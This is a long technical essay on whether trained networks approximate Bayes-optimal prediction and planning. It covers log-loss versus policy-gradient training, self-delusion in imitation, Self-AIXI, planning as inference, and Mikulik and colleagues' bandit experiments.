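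Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They add that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An observer could extract an accurate model even from a lookup table of the best first move for every bet.

### Does either implication run backwards?

The converse of the simulation lemma is false for a single task. An agent can estimate reward accurately, or have low regret, without an accurate model. For example, the rule "pull B until it fails, then pull A" is optimal in the two-pull game but contains no estimate of B's rate. A model can also be badly wrong about parts of the world that don't affect the reward. The theorem of Richens and colleagues establishes a form of the converse for agents that are competent at many goals, which together depend on every transition in the environment.

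An agent can have an accurate model without being competent at many goals, so the converse of their theorem is false. The greedy player, for example, has the same probabilities as the expectimax player but earns less. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could learn a good model and still fail through errors in planning. An agent with unlimited computation could always turn a correct model into an optimal policy by searching the whole tree. When computation is limited, there is probably no fast general method for turning models with hidden states into good policies, because it would also solve every other problem in PSPACE quickly, which few researchers believe is possible. Researchers also doubt that a network of moderate size could store the answers to all such problems in advance, so training can at best prepare an agent for some of them.

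## What training on prediction and training on reward push a network toward

If planning has no fast general method, a network must get its ability to plan from training on particular kinds of task. Developers mainly train networks by scoring either their predictions or the results of their actions. A Bayesian ideal would score best in both cases, but a single training example gives a network far more guidance towards that ideal when predictions are scored than when the results of actions are.

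### Why log loss leads to the Bayesian mixture

Suppose a network with memory trains on many copies of arm B, each with a success rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For each copy, the training program clears the network's memory and generates a run of successes and failures. The network never receives the success rate, but before each result it outputs a probability of success. Its log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss.

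Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why the best possible network in this setup is Bayesian. Let P(θ) be the frequency of task θ (here, a success rate), and let π(x) be the probability that the network gives to a whole sequence x. The expected loss is

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_x P(x\mid\theta)\,[-\log\pi(x)]=-\sum_x P(x)\log\pi(x),\qquad P(x)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)$$

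The loss on a sequence x doesn't depend on which task produced it, so only the sequence's overall frequency P(x) matters, and P is the Bayesian mixture. The expected loss equals the entropy of P, which the network can't change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's distribution π from P, which is zero only when π = P. So the mixture is the only minimum, even though the training program doesn't explicitly apply Bayes' rule.

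The updating comes from the data. Copies of B with high rates produce more of the runs that begin with a success, so two-thirds of those runs continue with another. After one success, a network that outputs 2/3 has an average loss of 0.637 on the next result, compared with 0.693 for an output of 1/2 and 0.838 for an output of 0.9.

Each symbol also gives the network a direct correction. The log loss is a sum with one term per symbol, as *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) writes it:

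$$-\log\pi(x_{1:N})=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\pi(x_n\mid x_{<n})$$

In training on prediction, a text of 1,000 symbols gives 1,000 loss terms, one for each symbol. If the network gave a probability of 0.2 to the symbol that appeared, gradient descent raises that symbol's score in proportion to 0.8, the shortfall from 1, and lowers every other symbol's score in proportion to the probability the network gave it. The network is therefore corrected toward the right answer even when its prediction was wrong. Early mistakes don't spoil the later data, because the data don't depend on the predictions.

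### Reaching the optimum is a separate matter

The argument above identifies the best predictor but doesn't show that training will find it. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) points out that training can find it only if some setting of the network's weights represents the mixture and gradient descent reaches that setting. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the minimum.

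The strength of this push depends on the tasks. Ten results from arm B can form 1,024 different sequences of successes and failures, but only the number of successes matters, so the network needs to distinguish just 11 cases. If the order mattered in arbitrary ways, the number of cases would double with every result.

Reward training over many tasks has a similar optimum, the Bayes-optimal policy. But Ortega and colleagues note that it is harder to reach, because the value of an action depends on the actions that follow, which the network is still learning. Training must therefore improve the policy using data from a worse one.

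In the two-pull game, early training can favour A, the wrong first pull. While the network still makes its second pull at random, starting with A earns 1.075 on average and starting with B earns only 1.025, because the network doesn't use what it learns from the first pull. If it makes the right second pull equally often after either start, B becomes the better start only when that rate exceeds about 93%. By then the network may have almost stopped trying B, and so have little data on what to do after it.

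### When most attempts earn nothing

Policy gradient methods are a standard way to train a network on reward. If φ stands for the network's weights and J for its expected reward, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a_t\mid h_t)\;G_t\Big]$$

where h<sub>t</sub> is the history before action a<sub>t</sub>, and G<sub>t</sub> is the total reward from that step onwards. The update makes each action the network took more probable, in proportion to the reward that followed. It contains no information about what an untried action would have earned. If an attempt earns nothing, every G<sub>t</sub> is zero and the attempt contributes nothing.

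Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 if the network gets all *n* two-way choices right, and 0 otherwise. A network that chooses at random succeeds with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>. With 20 choices and batches of 256 attempts, the first success takes about 4,096 batches on average. The expected gradient on each choice is about a million times smaller than the log-loss gradient from a single demonstration, which corrects all 20 choices at once.

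| Choices needed | Success if each is random | Success if each is right 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 59% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 35% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 12% |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1.5% |

The last column shows why it helps to start reward training from a network that already predicts well. It succeeds often enough for the gradient to have successful behavior to strengthen.

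Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that when the reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 otherwise, the policy-gradient loss is the same as the log loss on the network's own correct attempts. In that case, training on reward differs from training on prediction in where the data come from.

Their test case is finding a path between two nodes of a fixed graph. They assume that the network's choice of next node depends only on the current node and the target. If the network trains on a fixed set of example paths, the optimal network reproduces how often each next node followed each pair of current node and target. For pairs that never occur in the examples, the output can be anything, so the network may have learned both halves of a route and still fail to join them. Reward training does better because the network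 generates correct paths that weren't in the examples and then learns from them.

Despite this gain, policy-gradient training makes the network's answers less varied. Wang and colleagues show that variety keeps shrinking during training, even after the network solves every training problem. A penalty for moving away from the original network preserves some variety but reduces accuracy. The loss of variety matters for planning because a network that has settled on one route has few alternatives when that route is blocked.

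### What an imitator learns from an expert

A network trained on demonstrations learns to plan without searching for reward. It learns to predict an expert's next action, and log loss corrects its prediction at every step. What it learns depends on what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues show that if the expert knows the task and the network doesn't, the ideal imitator averages the expert's action probabilities over all possible tasks, weighting each task by its current probability. An agent that samples its actions from this average is doing Thompson sampling.

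On the two-armed machine, an expert who knows B's rate pulls B whenever that rate is above 0.55, which happens in 45% of games. A network that imitates the expert perfectly therefore starts with B in 45% of games and, like any Thompson sampler in the two-pull game, earns less than the greedy player. The expert never pulls an arm to gain information, so the demonstrations contain no exploration to copy. To teach the optimal policy, the demonstrator would have to be as uncertain about B as the network is.

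An imitator can also mistake its own choices for evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes two closed boxes, one with a prize inside and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that a prize follows every choice the expert makes. If the model must choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. It then treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's and predicts the prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

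The error is one extra factor in Bayes' rule. After action a and observation o, the two ways of updating beliefs about the task θ are

$$\text{deluded: } P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)\qquad\qquad\text{correct: } P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

before rescaling. The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that an expert facing task θ would take action a. It is real evidence when an expert acted, but an agent's own action says nothing about facts the agent didn't know. Only the result of the action does.

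Ortega and colleagues also give an example with five arms. The best arm wins 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, it should divide the odds that arm 3, rather than any given other arm, is the best by three. The deluded model also multiplies those odds by six, because an expert is six times as likely to pull the best arm as any given other arm. Its probability that arm 3 is the best rises from 0.20 to 0.33, when it should fall to about 0.08. In one of their three sample runs, the deluded model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, though arm 1 was the best. With the correct update, the model was pulling mostly arm 1 by the end of all three runs.

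More recordings don't solve the problem, because they show only what the expert did after his own actions. The network needs to learn what the expert would do in the same hidden task after the network had acted differently. An expert who is present during training can supply this by revealing, after each of the network's actions, what he would have done. The network is then trained on that answer with the log loss. The delusion also disappears if the recordings contain everything the expert relied on, and it does little harm if observations soon reveal the task.

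Reward training avoids the error because the network learns from its own choices, which reflect no knowledge the network lacks. Text written by people is more like the expert's recordings, since writers know and intend things that they leave out. A language model trained only to predict this text is therefore vulnerable to self-delusion, and later reinforcement learning on its own output should reduce it.

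### Copying a search, or copying oneself

A search algorithm can replace the expert. In game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, a network suggests moves, a search improves on them, and the network then trains to predict the improved moves. This turns a single reward at the end of a game into a target for every move. The search has no more information than the network, so unlike the expert who knows B's rate, it can demonstrate exploration. The search requires a model of the environment, and the network's amortised planning is most reliable in positions like those the search covered.

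Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, take this idea to its limit with an agent called Self-AIXI. It keeps AIXI's mixture over environments and adds a mixture over policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. For each action available now, it estimates the reward from taking that action and then behaving as it predicts it will:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\;\sum_\pi \omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\;Q_\nu^\pi(h,a)$$

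Here ω and w are the current weights of the policies π and environments ν given the history h, and Q is the expected future reward. AIXI looks for the best action at every later point in the tree, whereas Self-AIXI does so only for the present step, though it must still average over possible futures. By its own estimate, each action Self-AIXI chooses is at least as good as the behaviour it had predicted. It then updates its self-prediction on that choice, so improvements can build on one another.

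Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected value approaches AIXI's over time under three conditions. The mixture over environments must contain the true environment, and the mixture over policies must contain Self-AIXI's own policy. The third condition limits how far the agent's later behaviour can fall short of the best possible after actions it doesn't take. On average, the largest shortfall after any action can be only slightly larger than the shortfall after the action the agent takes. If each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, it can be at most about 1% larger. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic cases, but they don't prove it.

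A long series of two-pull games shows why a condition like this is necessary. Suppose the agent predicts that it would play at random after starting with B. It therefore prefers to start with A and never observes how well it would play after B. It will correct the mistake if its predictions about its own play carry over from similar situations, but otherwise it may start with A forever.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Self-AIXI depends on the prior just as AIXI does. Catt and colleagues also prove that Self-AIXI learns to act optimally wherever some policy can, but the proof needs a further assumption, and they hadn't found an interesting class of environments that satisfies it. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two. Both approximations used tree search to estimate values, so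 the experiments don't show that self-prediction works without search in practice.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that a practical version of AIXI would need an explicit drive to explore, because it couldn't look ahead exhaustively as AIXI does. The paper adds a term to Self-AIXI that pulls the agent's predictions of its own actions towards the optimal policy. But a learning agent doesn't know that policy, and the paper reports no experiments.

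Language models can also be trained with reward on their written reasoning. The policy-gradient formula stays the same, but the actions now include every word of the reasoning as well as the answer. Rewarding a correct answer makes all the text before it more probable, including any steps where the model proposed an option, checked it and went back. The weights can then hold a search procedure as well as the results of earlier searches, and the model can run that procedure for longer on harder problems. As in the table above, the weakness is that a single reward at the end credits useful steps and digressions alike, and it directly strengthens only the kinds of reasoning the model already sometimes writes.

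### Is planning just another prediction problem?

If planning were a form of prediction, a good predictor could plan without any of this extra training. Researchers have long pursued this idea, called "planning as inference". They assume that the goal is reached and use the model to infer which actions probably led to it. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) shows that the literature uses this name for several different calculations, and that none of the usual ones is planning when actions have uncertain outcomes.

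The two-pull game separates them. Marginal inference averages over later actions as if the agent chose them at random. Marginal MAP inference (MAP stands for "maximum a posteriori") looks for the best fixed list of actions, which the agent then follows whatever happens. Planning looks for the best rule for reacting to what happens. When rewards simply add up, the three calculations give these values:

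| Calculation | Second pull | Value of starting with A | Value of starting with B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | Random | 1.075 | 1.025 |
| Marginal MAP | Best choice fixed in advance | 1.100 | 1.050 |
| Planning | Best choice after seeing the first result | 1.100 | 1.108 |

All three start from the same correct probabilities, but only planning chooses B. In a deterministic world, the best fixed list is as good as the best rule, because there are no surprises to react to.

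The mathematical difference is small. Each type of inference maximises the same measure of fit to the model and the rewards, plus an entropy term H, which credits the solution for remaining uncertain. For states x<sub>t</sub> and actions a<sub>t</sub>, marginal inference and planning differ by

$$H_{\text{marginal}}-H_{\text{planning}}=\sum_t H(a_t\mid x_t)$$

This is the uncertainty about which action the agent will take in each state. Marginal inference gives credit for that uncertainty, and planning doesn't.

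Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compared the methods on 5,000 small artificial problems. Their approximate version of planning inference made the best choices when outcomes were highly random, but exact versions of the older methods did better when outcomes were nearly certain. In another test, the agent could give up some reward to reduce how much it had to react to events. A planner based on marginal MAP did this and earned a reward of 0.33, while their planner kept reacting and earned 1.

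That work assumes that the agent knows how its world behaves. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to worlds with unknown parameters. It uses the same planning correction, because without it the calculation can include lucky outcomes that no policy can bring about. A second correction adds terms that reward the agent for gaining information. These terms stand in for the belief updates that expectimax makes inside its tree, because the paper's policies react to the state of the world but not to the agent's changing beliefs. In three grid worlds, the full method did better than versions without either correction.

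Asking a sequence model for actions that lead to a high score also causes self-delusion. *Shaking the foundations* points out that choosing a goal is itself an action. A model that conditions on success therefore treats the agent's chosen goal as evidence about the hidden task. In the example with the boxes, it would again predict that the prize was in whichever box it opened.

Planning is a kind of inference, but it is a different calculation from predicting the next symbol. Training on log loss pushes a network to plan only where prediction requires planning, for example when the training data include the moves of a good planner.

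### What the 2026 proofs assume

Several recent theorems go beyond describing the optimum and show that training can reach a particular procedure. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, study a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models. They prove that a single layer can carry out one update of two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, SARSA and actor-critic, from a record of recent actions and rewards, without changing its weights. After training on 5,000 random environments with nine states and four actions, the transformer closely matched the original algorithms on 100 new environments.

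This network learned by copying the updates that the real algorithm computed, so it had a target at every step and never had to find reward on its own. The proof also requires the network's weights to start close to the solution, and it covers only a simplified, linear form of the transformer's attention mechanism. The algorithm the network copied improves a policy from experience and doesn't look ahead.

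Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study training on reward alone in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*. An agent explores a hidden tree with k branches at every branching point and earns a reward only when it reaches the goal at the end of a branch. An illegal move, such as trying the same branch twice, ends the attempt. They prove that policy gradient can teach a small transformer depth-first search, which follows a branch to its end, backs up, and tries the next. One part of the network tracks which branches the agent has tried, and another detects dead ends.

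This result depends on the order of training. The network first trains on single-level trees, where an untrained agent with three branches finds the goal on its first move a quarter of the time. After this stage alone, its success rate on deeper trees falls by about a factor of k with each extra level. A second stage on two-level trees teaches it to back up from branching points it has exhausted, and it then succeeds on much deeper trees. The result in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) also depends on the training examples.

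Yang and colleagues simplify the network by setting many of its weights to zero in advance and freezing most of the rest during the second stage. Their proof also uses the exact average gradient, which avoids the long runs of failed attempts that real training would have to sample. Even so, their bound on the length of the second stage grows by a factor of k for each level of depth the network must eventually handle.

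The task also requires little planning. When every branch is equally likely to lead to the goal, all policies that always succeed take the same number of steps on average, so looking ahead doesn't help. The order in which a policy tries branches matters when some are more likely to lead there. Yang and colleagues prove that the best policy then tries the most likely branches first, provided that later rewards count slightly less. They also prove that a small transformer can represent this policy, but their evidence that training finds it comes from simulations, not a proof.

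## Small networks compared with exactly computed optimal agents

The proofs about small transformers show that training can reach a good procedure under idealised conditions. To find out whether ordinary training does too, researchers need tasks simple enough that they can calculate the best possible predictions and actions and compare them with a network's. Mikulik and colleagues did this for both prediction and action in one study, so their paper comes closest to directly testing whether trained networks do both equally well. Their results support a strong claim about prediction and a weaker one about action.

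### Fourteen tasks with a known optimum

Every task lasts 20 steps. At the start of each episode, a program draws a hidden parameter from a fixed prior. In ten of the tasks the network only predicts observations, such as the flips of a coin with an unknown bias or noisy measurements of an unknown quantity. The Bayesian mixture for each of these tasks has a simple formula that needs only a few running totals. The other four tasks are two-armed bandits. Each pull gives a reward of 0 or 1 in two of them, and a reward with Gaussian noise in the other two.

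On each task, Mikulik and colleagues trained ten LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what their memory keeps. The prediction networks had layers 32 units wide and trained on log loss for 10 million steps. The bandit networks had layers 256 units wide and trained on reward, with a policy-gradient method, for 100 million steps. The tenfold difference in steps fits the argument that reward gives a network less guidance than prediction does. But the researchers chose the settings to make training converge reliably, not to compare the two kinds of training, so the difference doesn't measure that effect.

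### How Gittins indices find the best pull

The optimal agent only needs to apply the formula to make predictions, but in bandit problems it has to weigh what it would learn about both arms from each pull. Calculating this directly would require working through the whole tree of possible games. Mikulik and colleagues avoided this with Gittins indices, which split the two-armed problem into two separate one-armed problems.

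The index of an arm is the answer to a hypothetical question. Suppose the player could choose between this arm and a second one that pays at a known rate λ, and could switch to the known arm at any time. How high would λ have to be before the uncertain arm was no longer worth trying? If each reward counts γ times as much as the one before, the answer is

$$\lambda^*=\max_{\tau}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t<\tau}\gamma^t r_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t<\tau}\gamma^t\big]}$$

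where r<sub>t</sub> is the reward from pull t and τ is any rule for when to give up on the arm. The fraction is the reward the arm earns per unit of discounted time.

An arm with a uniform prior, like arm B, has an index of 0.559 when each reward counts half as much as the last. A player who leaves after a failure on the first pull, and otherwise stays forever, gets a discounted reward of 1/2 + 1/3 over a discounted time of 1.5, which is a ratio of 0.556. A player who is also willing to leave after a later failure can raise the ratio to the full 0.559. The arm's estimated rate is only 0.5, so the extra 0.059 is the value of being able to learn about it. Mikulik and colleagues used γ = 0.95, which makes the future matter more and raises the same arm's index to about 0.76.

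John Gittins proved that always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal if the arms are independent and the game never ends. In a game of 20 pulls with two arms that each give a reward of 0 or 1, there are 8,855 combinations of successes and failures at which the player must choose an arm, but a table of indices needs only 210 entries, one for each record a single arm could have.

The games in the experiment, however, end after 20 pulls. On the last pull, the right choice is the arm with the higher estimate, but an index calculated for an endless game may still favour the arm the player has tried less. An index rule is therefore only close to optimal in a game of fixed length. The error is probably small, but it matters when the differences under study are small.

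### How close the networks came

Mikulik and colleagues compared predictions by summing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimal agent's predictions and the network's over the 20 steps. For a coin with a uniform prior, training reduced the median total from 3.178 to 0.006. That is about 0.0003 per prediction, equivalent to an error of roughly one percentage point when the correct probability is near 50%. Across the ten tasks, the totals after training ranged from 0.001 to 0.066.

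The same measure doesn't work for bandits because there may be several optimal policies. For example, if two arms have identical priors, they are equally good choices for the first pull, so two perfect players could disagree half the time. The researchers compared rewards instead. They credited each pull with the arm's true average payoff, which removes some of the luck.

| Bandit task | Reward gap before training | Reward gap after training |
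| --- | --- | --- |
| Pays 0 or 1, same uniform prior for both arms | 0.109 | 0.005 |
| Pays 0 or 1, one arm favoured by the prior | 0.151 | 0.004 |
| Gaussian payoffs, arms vary widely | 0.415 | 0.010 |
| Gaussian payoffs, arms vary little | 0.083 | 0.002 |

These figures must be averages per pull. In the first task, a player who ignores the results earns 10 on average over 20 pulls. A player who tries one arm, then stays with it if it succeeds and switches permanently to another if it fails, earns about 11.6. The optimal agent must do at least that well, so an untrained network's total gap can't be as small as 0.109. On that reading, the optimal agent earns about 12.2 over 20 pulls and the trained network about 12.1.

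The ten networks trained on each task ended up behaving nearly the same, although they differed early in training. They learned different parts of an episode at different times during training. Networks trained on 20-step episodes still did well when Mikulik and colleagues extended the episodes to 30 steps. Networks that saw only the last few steps did much worse, so memory of earlier steps was necessary.

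Training left errors of similar relative size on the uniform coin and the uniform bandit, and prediction's apparent advantage comes from the choice of measure. Training removed 99.8% of the initial divergence from the ideal for the coin and about 95% of the initial reward gap for the bandit. But small divergences grow with the square of the error in the probability, so the 0.19% of the divergence that remained corresponds to about 4% of the original error. That is close to the 5% of the reward gap that remained for the bandit.

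### How many mistakes can a small reward gap hide?

The reward gap also does not show what kind of mistakes a network makes. In the uniform bandit, a greedy player that breaks ties in favour of the arm it has tried less is exactly optimal in games of up to four pulls. If games never ended, then in a quarter of them this player would never try the second arm, because the first arm's successes would always outnumber its failures.

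That sounds like a serious failure to explore, but it costs very little. If the first arm pays at rate θ, and θ is above one half, the chance that the player never leaves it is 2θ − 1. The second arm is better by an average of (1 − θ)²/2, counting it as zero when it is worse. The average cost per pull is therefore

$$\int_{1/2}^{1}(2\theta-1)\,\frac{(1-\theta)^2}{2}\,d\theta=\frac{1}{192}\approx 0.005.$$

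A greedy player mostly gets stuck on arms that are good anyway. Getting stuck is only one of its mistakes, and a game of 20 pulls is different from an endless one, but the reward lost this way is the same size as the trained network's shortfall from the optimal agent. The network's reward alone is therefore not enough evidence that it explores as the optimal agent does. Mikulik and colleagues compared their networks with untrained ones and with ones that had short memories. A greedy player would have been a more informative comparison.

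Exploring also sacrifices unusually little reward in these tasks. In three of the four bandits, the two arms start with the same prior, so the player loses no expected reward by trying either one first. In the fourth, the prior gives one arm an average reward rate of 2/3 and the other 1/3. Always pulling the favoured arm yields an average of 0.667 a pull, and a player who knew which arm was better would average 0.700. Exploring can therefore add at most 0.033 a pull, while learning which arm is usually better adds 0.167 over choosing at random.

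### Do the network and the optimal agent keep the same records?

Mikulik and colleagues then looked inside the networks. They used a test from computer science in which machine A simulates machine B if B's internal states can be consistently translated into states of A that give the same outputs. They trained a small neural network to do the translation and ran the test in both directions.

In the first direction, the researchers translated the trained network's memory into the optimal agent's running totals and calculated what the optimal agent would do with them. The results matched the network's own outputs well. The average divergence was 0.0006 for the uniform coin, and the difference in reward was 0.002 per pull for the uniform bandit.

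For bandits, though, this result adds little to the behavioural one. If the translator can recover the counts of successes and failures from the network's memory, the optimal agent will use them to choose the best action, and comparing that action with the network's own measures the reward gap again. Consistent with this, the differences on the four bandits before training were 0.114, 0.150, 0.419 and 0.085, almost identical to the gaps in the table above.

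A flexible translator can often recover the counts even from an untrained recurrent network. Such a network tends to end up in a different state after each different history, so its memory contains a full record in scrambled form. On the bandit with a favoured arm, the translator recovered the optimal agent's state slightly less accurately after the network was trained than before. A reviewer of the Mikulik and colleagues paper raised a related doubt, that the structural findings might be partly due to the power of the translator.

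The test in the other direction is more demanding. The researchers translated the optimal agent's totals into a memory state, placed it in the network and checked whether the network then gave the optimal output. Training clearly helped on most prediction tasks but didn't help at all on bandits. The divergence fell from 0.152 to 0.030 for the uniform coin and from 0.176 to 0.010 for a three-sided die with a uniform prior, but only from 1.277 to 0.746 for precise Gaussian measurements.

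| Bandit task | Reward lost with an implanted state, untrained network | Same, trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform priors | 0.045 | 0.104 |
| One arm favoured | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Gaussian, arms vary widely | 0.438 | 0.430 |
| Gaussian, arms vary little | 0.060 | 0.068 |

In three of the four tasks, a trained network with an implanted state did about as badly as an untrained network playing normally.

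Mikulik and colleagues attribute the mismatch to networks keeping more information than they need. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the optimal agent the same totals, but a network may store them differently, and training does not penalise this. One state of the optimal agent would then correspond to several states of the network, with no single correct translation. The method may also contribute to the mismatch. A bandit network's memory contains 512 numbers, and the researchers set only the few combinations of them that varied most, leaving the rest at their average values. In the uniform bandit, those combinations covered 96% of the variation, but the choice of arm could depend on the other 4%.

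The evidence that the networks share a structure with the optimal agents is reasonably good for prediction and weak for action. The experiment couldn't confirm that the bandit networks use the same method as the optimal agent, but it didn't show that they use a different one.

### Prediction on harder sources

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) extended the work on prediction beyond coins to sources whose statistics change at moments the network isn't told about. It found that several kinds of network closely approximated the Bayes-optimal predictors. This is a harder test because the network must judge when to disregard old data. Suppose a coin gives eight heads and then three tails. If its bias is fixed, with a uniform prior, the probability of heads next is 9/13, or 0.69. If there was a 5% chance that the bias was redrawn after the eighth flip, the three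 tails make it more likely than not that the bias changed, and the correct probability drops to 0.33.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to train networks towards Solomonoff induction. They used three kinds of data and five types of network, each in three sizes. The first kind of data came from binary sources in which the probability of the next symbol depends on a varying number of previous symbols, up to 24. Context Tree Weighting, which Veness and colleagues used in their approximation of AIXI, is an exact Bayesian predictor for these sources. The largest transformer matched it on sequences of 256 symbols, and the largest LSTM came close.

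When Grau-Moya and colleagues extended the sequences to 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed but the LSTMs continued to predict well. An exact Bayesian predictor doesn't break down on longer sequences, so the transformers had learned to match it only at the lengths they had trained on.

The second kind of data came from 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and the third from random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues built a simple universal computer with seven instructions, ran the programs on it for up to 1,000 steps and trained the networks to predict the output. A perfectly trained network would converge to Solomonoff induction if programs, running time, data and network capacity were unlimited.

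Nobody can calculate the optimum for this third source, so the researchers used a bound instead. If a program of ℓ bits prints a sequence, the Solomonoff mixture gives that sequence a probability of at least 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so the mixture's total log loss is at most ℓ bits. Every network did better than the bound calculated from the programs behind the data. This is impressive in one respect, since the networks never saw the programs. For a 50-bit program that prints 256 symbols from the alphabet of 17, the bound is 50 bits, while uniform guessing would have a log loss of about 1,046 bits. But many programs may print the same sequence, so the ideal predictor's loss might be only 30 bits, and a network with a loss of 49 bits would beat the bound but still be far from the ideal.

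Networks trained on the random programs also transferred some of what they had learned to the other two sources, though the gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks was small. Larger networks predicted better on all three kinds of data, but Grau-Moya and colleagues note that they can't guarantee their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction.

All these scores are averages over thousands of sequences from the training source, and as Li and Teng proved, a good average can hide large errors on rare kinds of sequence. Their theory suggests that training more on rare tasks could reduce these errors. If a fraction λ of the training data comes from one family of tasks, the extra error on that family is at most of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, where η is how far the network's average loss exceeds the minimum. Raising a family's share from one in a million to one in ten shrinks the second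 term by a factor of 100,000, if training still achieves the same η. Choosing which tasks to add requires knowing in advance which rare ones will matter. The bound also covers only sequences as long as the training ones, so it doesn't explain why the transformers failed at 1,024 symbols.

### When exploring means giving up reward

For action, the natural next step is a task in which exploring means giving up substantial immediate reward. In the two-pull game, early training can favour A because the network doesn't yet use what it learns from B. Settling on A reduces the reward by less than 1% there, but the same problem can cause a much larger loss in other games. Suppose a game has ten rounds and a safe lever that earns 1 each time. In the first round, the player can instead read a code, which earns nothing. Entering the code in any later round earns 2. The best plan is to read the code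 and use it nine times, for a total of 18, while a player who always pulls the lever earns 10.

Early in training, a network might read the code but enter it only one time in twenty, and pull the lever the rest of the time. Reading then earns it 9.45 in total, so reward training teaches it to stop reading.

A better memory doesn't solve this problem. VariBAD, a method from 2019, gives an agent an explicit belief about which task it faces. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) describes VariBAD as training the belief and the policy separately, with an objective for the belief that approximates Bayesian inference. The belief therefore gets plentiful feedback from prediction, but the policy still depends on reward to learn which actions are worth taking for the information they provide.

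### Putting a planner back into the network

de Vries and colleagues add explicit planning to this kind of agent. Before each action, their system imagines a number of possible futures and updates its belief along each one, as expectimax does inside its tree. It gives more weight to futures with high reward and high estimated value at the end, discards some of the weaker ones and copies the stronger ones. The policy network then trains to imitate the choices that result. They note that earlier planners for VariBAD didn't update the belief as they looked ahead, so those planners had no way to value an action for what it would teach.

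They tested the method on two small problems, with 30 training runs for each setting. In the first, an agent searches an open grid for a hidden goal over six episodes of ten moves, and remembers what it learned in earlier episodes. More planning clearly helped. The smallest planner looked one step ahead with 8 imagined futures, and the largest looked four steps ahead with 32. Because the depth and the number of futures increased together, the experiment can't separate the benefit of looking further ahead from the benefit of sampling more futures.

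In the second problem, the agent has 20 tries to find inputs that give a high value of an unknown function, and it receives each value as its reward. More planning made the agent slightly worse here. De Vries and colleagues suspect that simulating a few futures adds useful randomness, while simulating more makes the agent too greedy. It may matter more that the planner looked only one step ahead on this problem, however many futures it simulated. It accounted for later benefits only through the network's own estimate of future value, so extra samples couldn't correct an estimate that undervalued exploration.

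The two problems also differ in how much reward the agent gives up by exploring. On the grid, only the goal square gives a reward, so the agent loses nothing by looking around until it finds the goal. With the unknown function, trying a new input means giving up the reward from the best input found so far. Planning helped only on the grid, but a method for balancing exploration against known rewards should ideally help more on the unknown function, where the two conflict.

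These results don't establish an advantage over ordinary reward training either. The comparison agent, a recurrent network trained on reward without planning, failed to learn anything useful, and de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that poor tuning may be the reason. Their own agents stopped improving early and then got slightly worse. They also didn't calculate the optimal policy for either problem, so nobody knows how far their agents fall short of it.

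### From two arms to large models

Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. They say that either condition may fail on more complex tasks, and that further work is needed to find out what kinds of imperfect solution result. Within those limits, the experiments are valuable because they show that a recurrent network can learn to predict almost exactly as a Bayesian would, and can earn nearly the optimal reward in a game that calls for some exploration, without running any search when it acts.

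The conference's reviewers were less willing to generalise. One reviewer of the paper by Mikulik and colleagues wondered why anyone would expect the networks not to be optimal on such simple problems, and wanted tests on tasks outside the training set. A network can match the optimal agent on familiar games but have learned regularities that fail elsewhere, as happened later with the transformers on long sequences. The area chair recommended acceptance but doubted that tasks with a calculable solution resemble important problems.

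That last objection is hard to answer because the method needs a known prior and an optimum that researchers can compute, and a language model has neither. Its training text doesn't come from a list of tasks with stated probabilities, so researchers have no agreed prior for calculating its ideal predictions. Its actions also often have consequences too complicated to search exhaustively.

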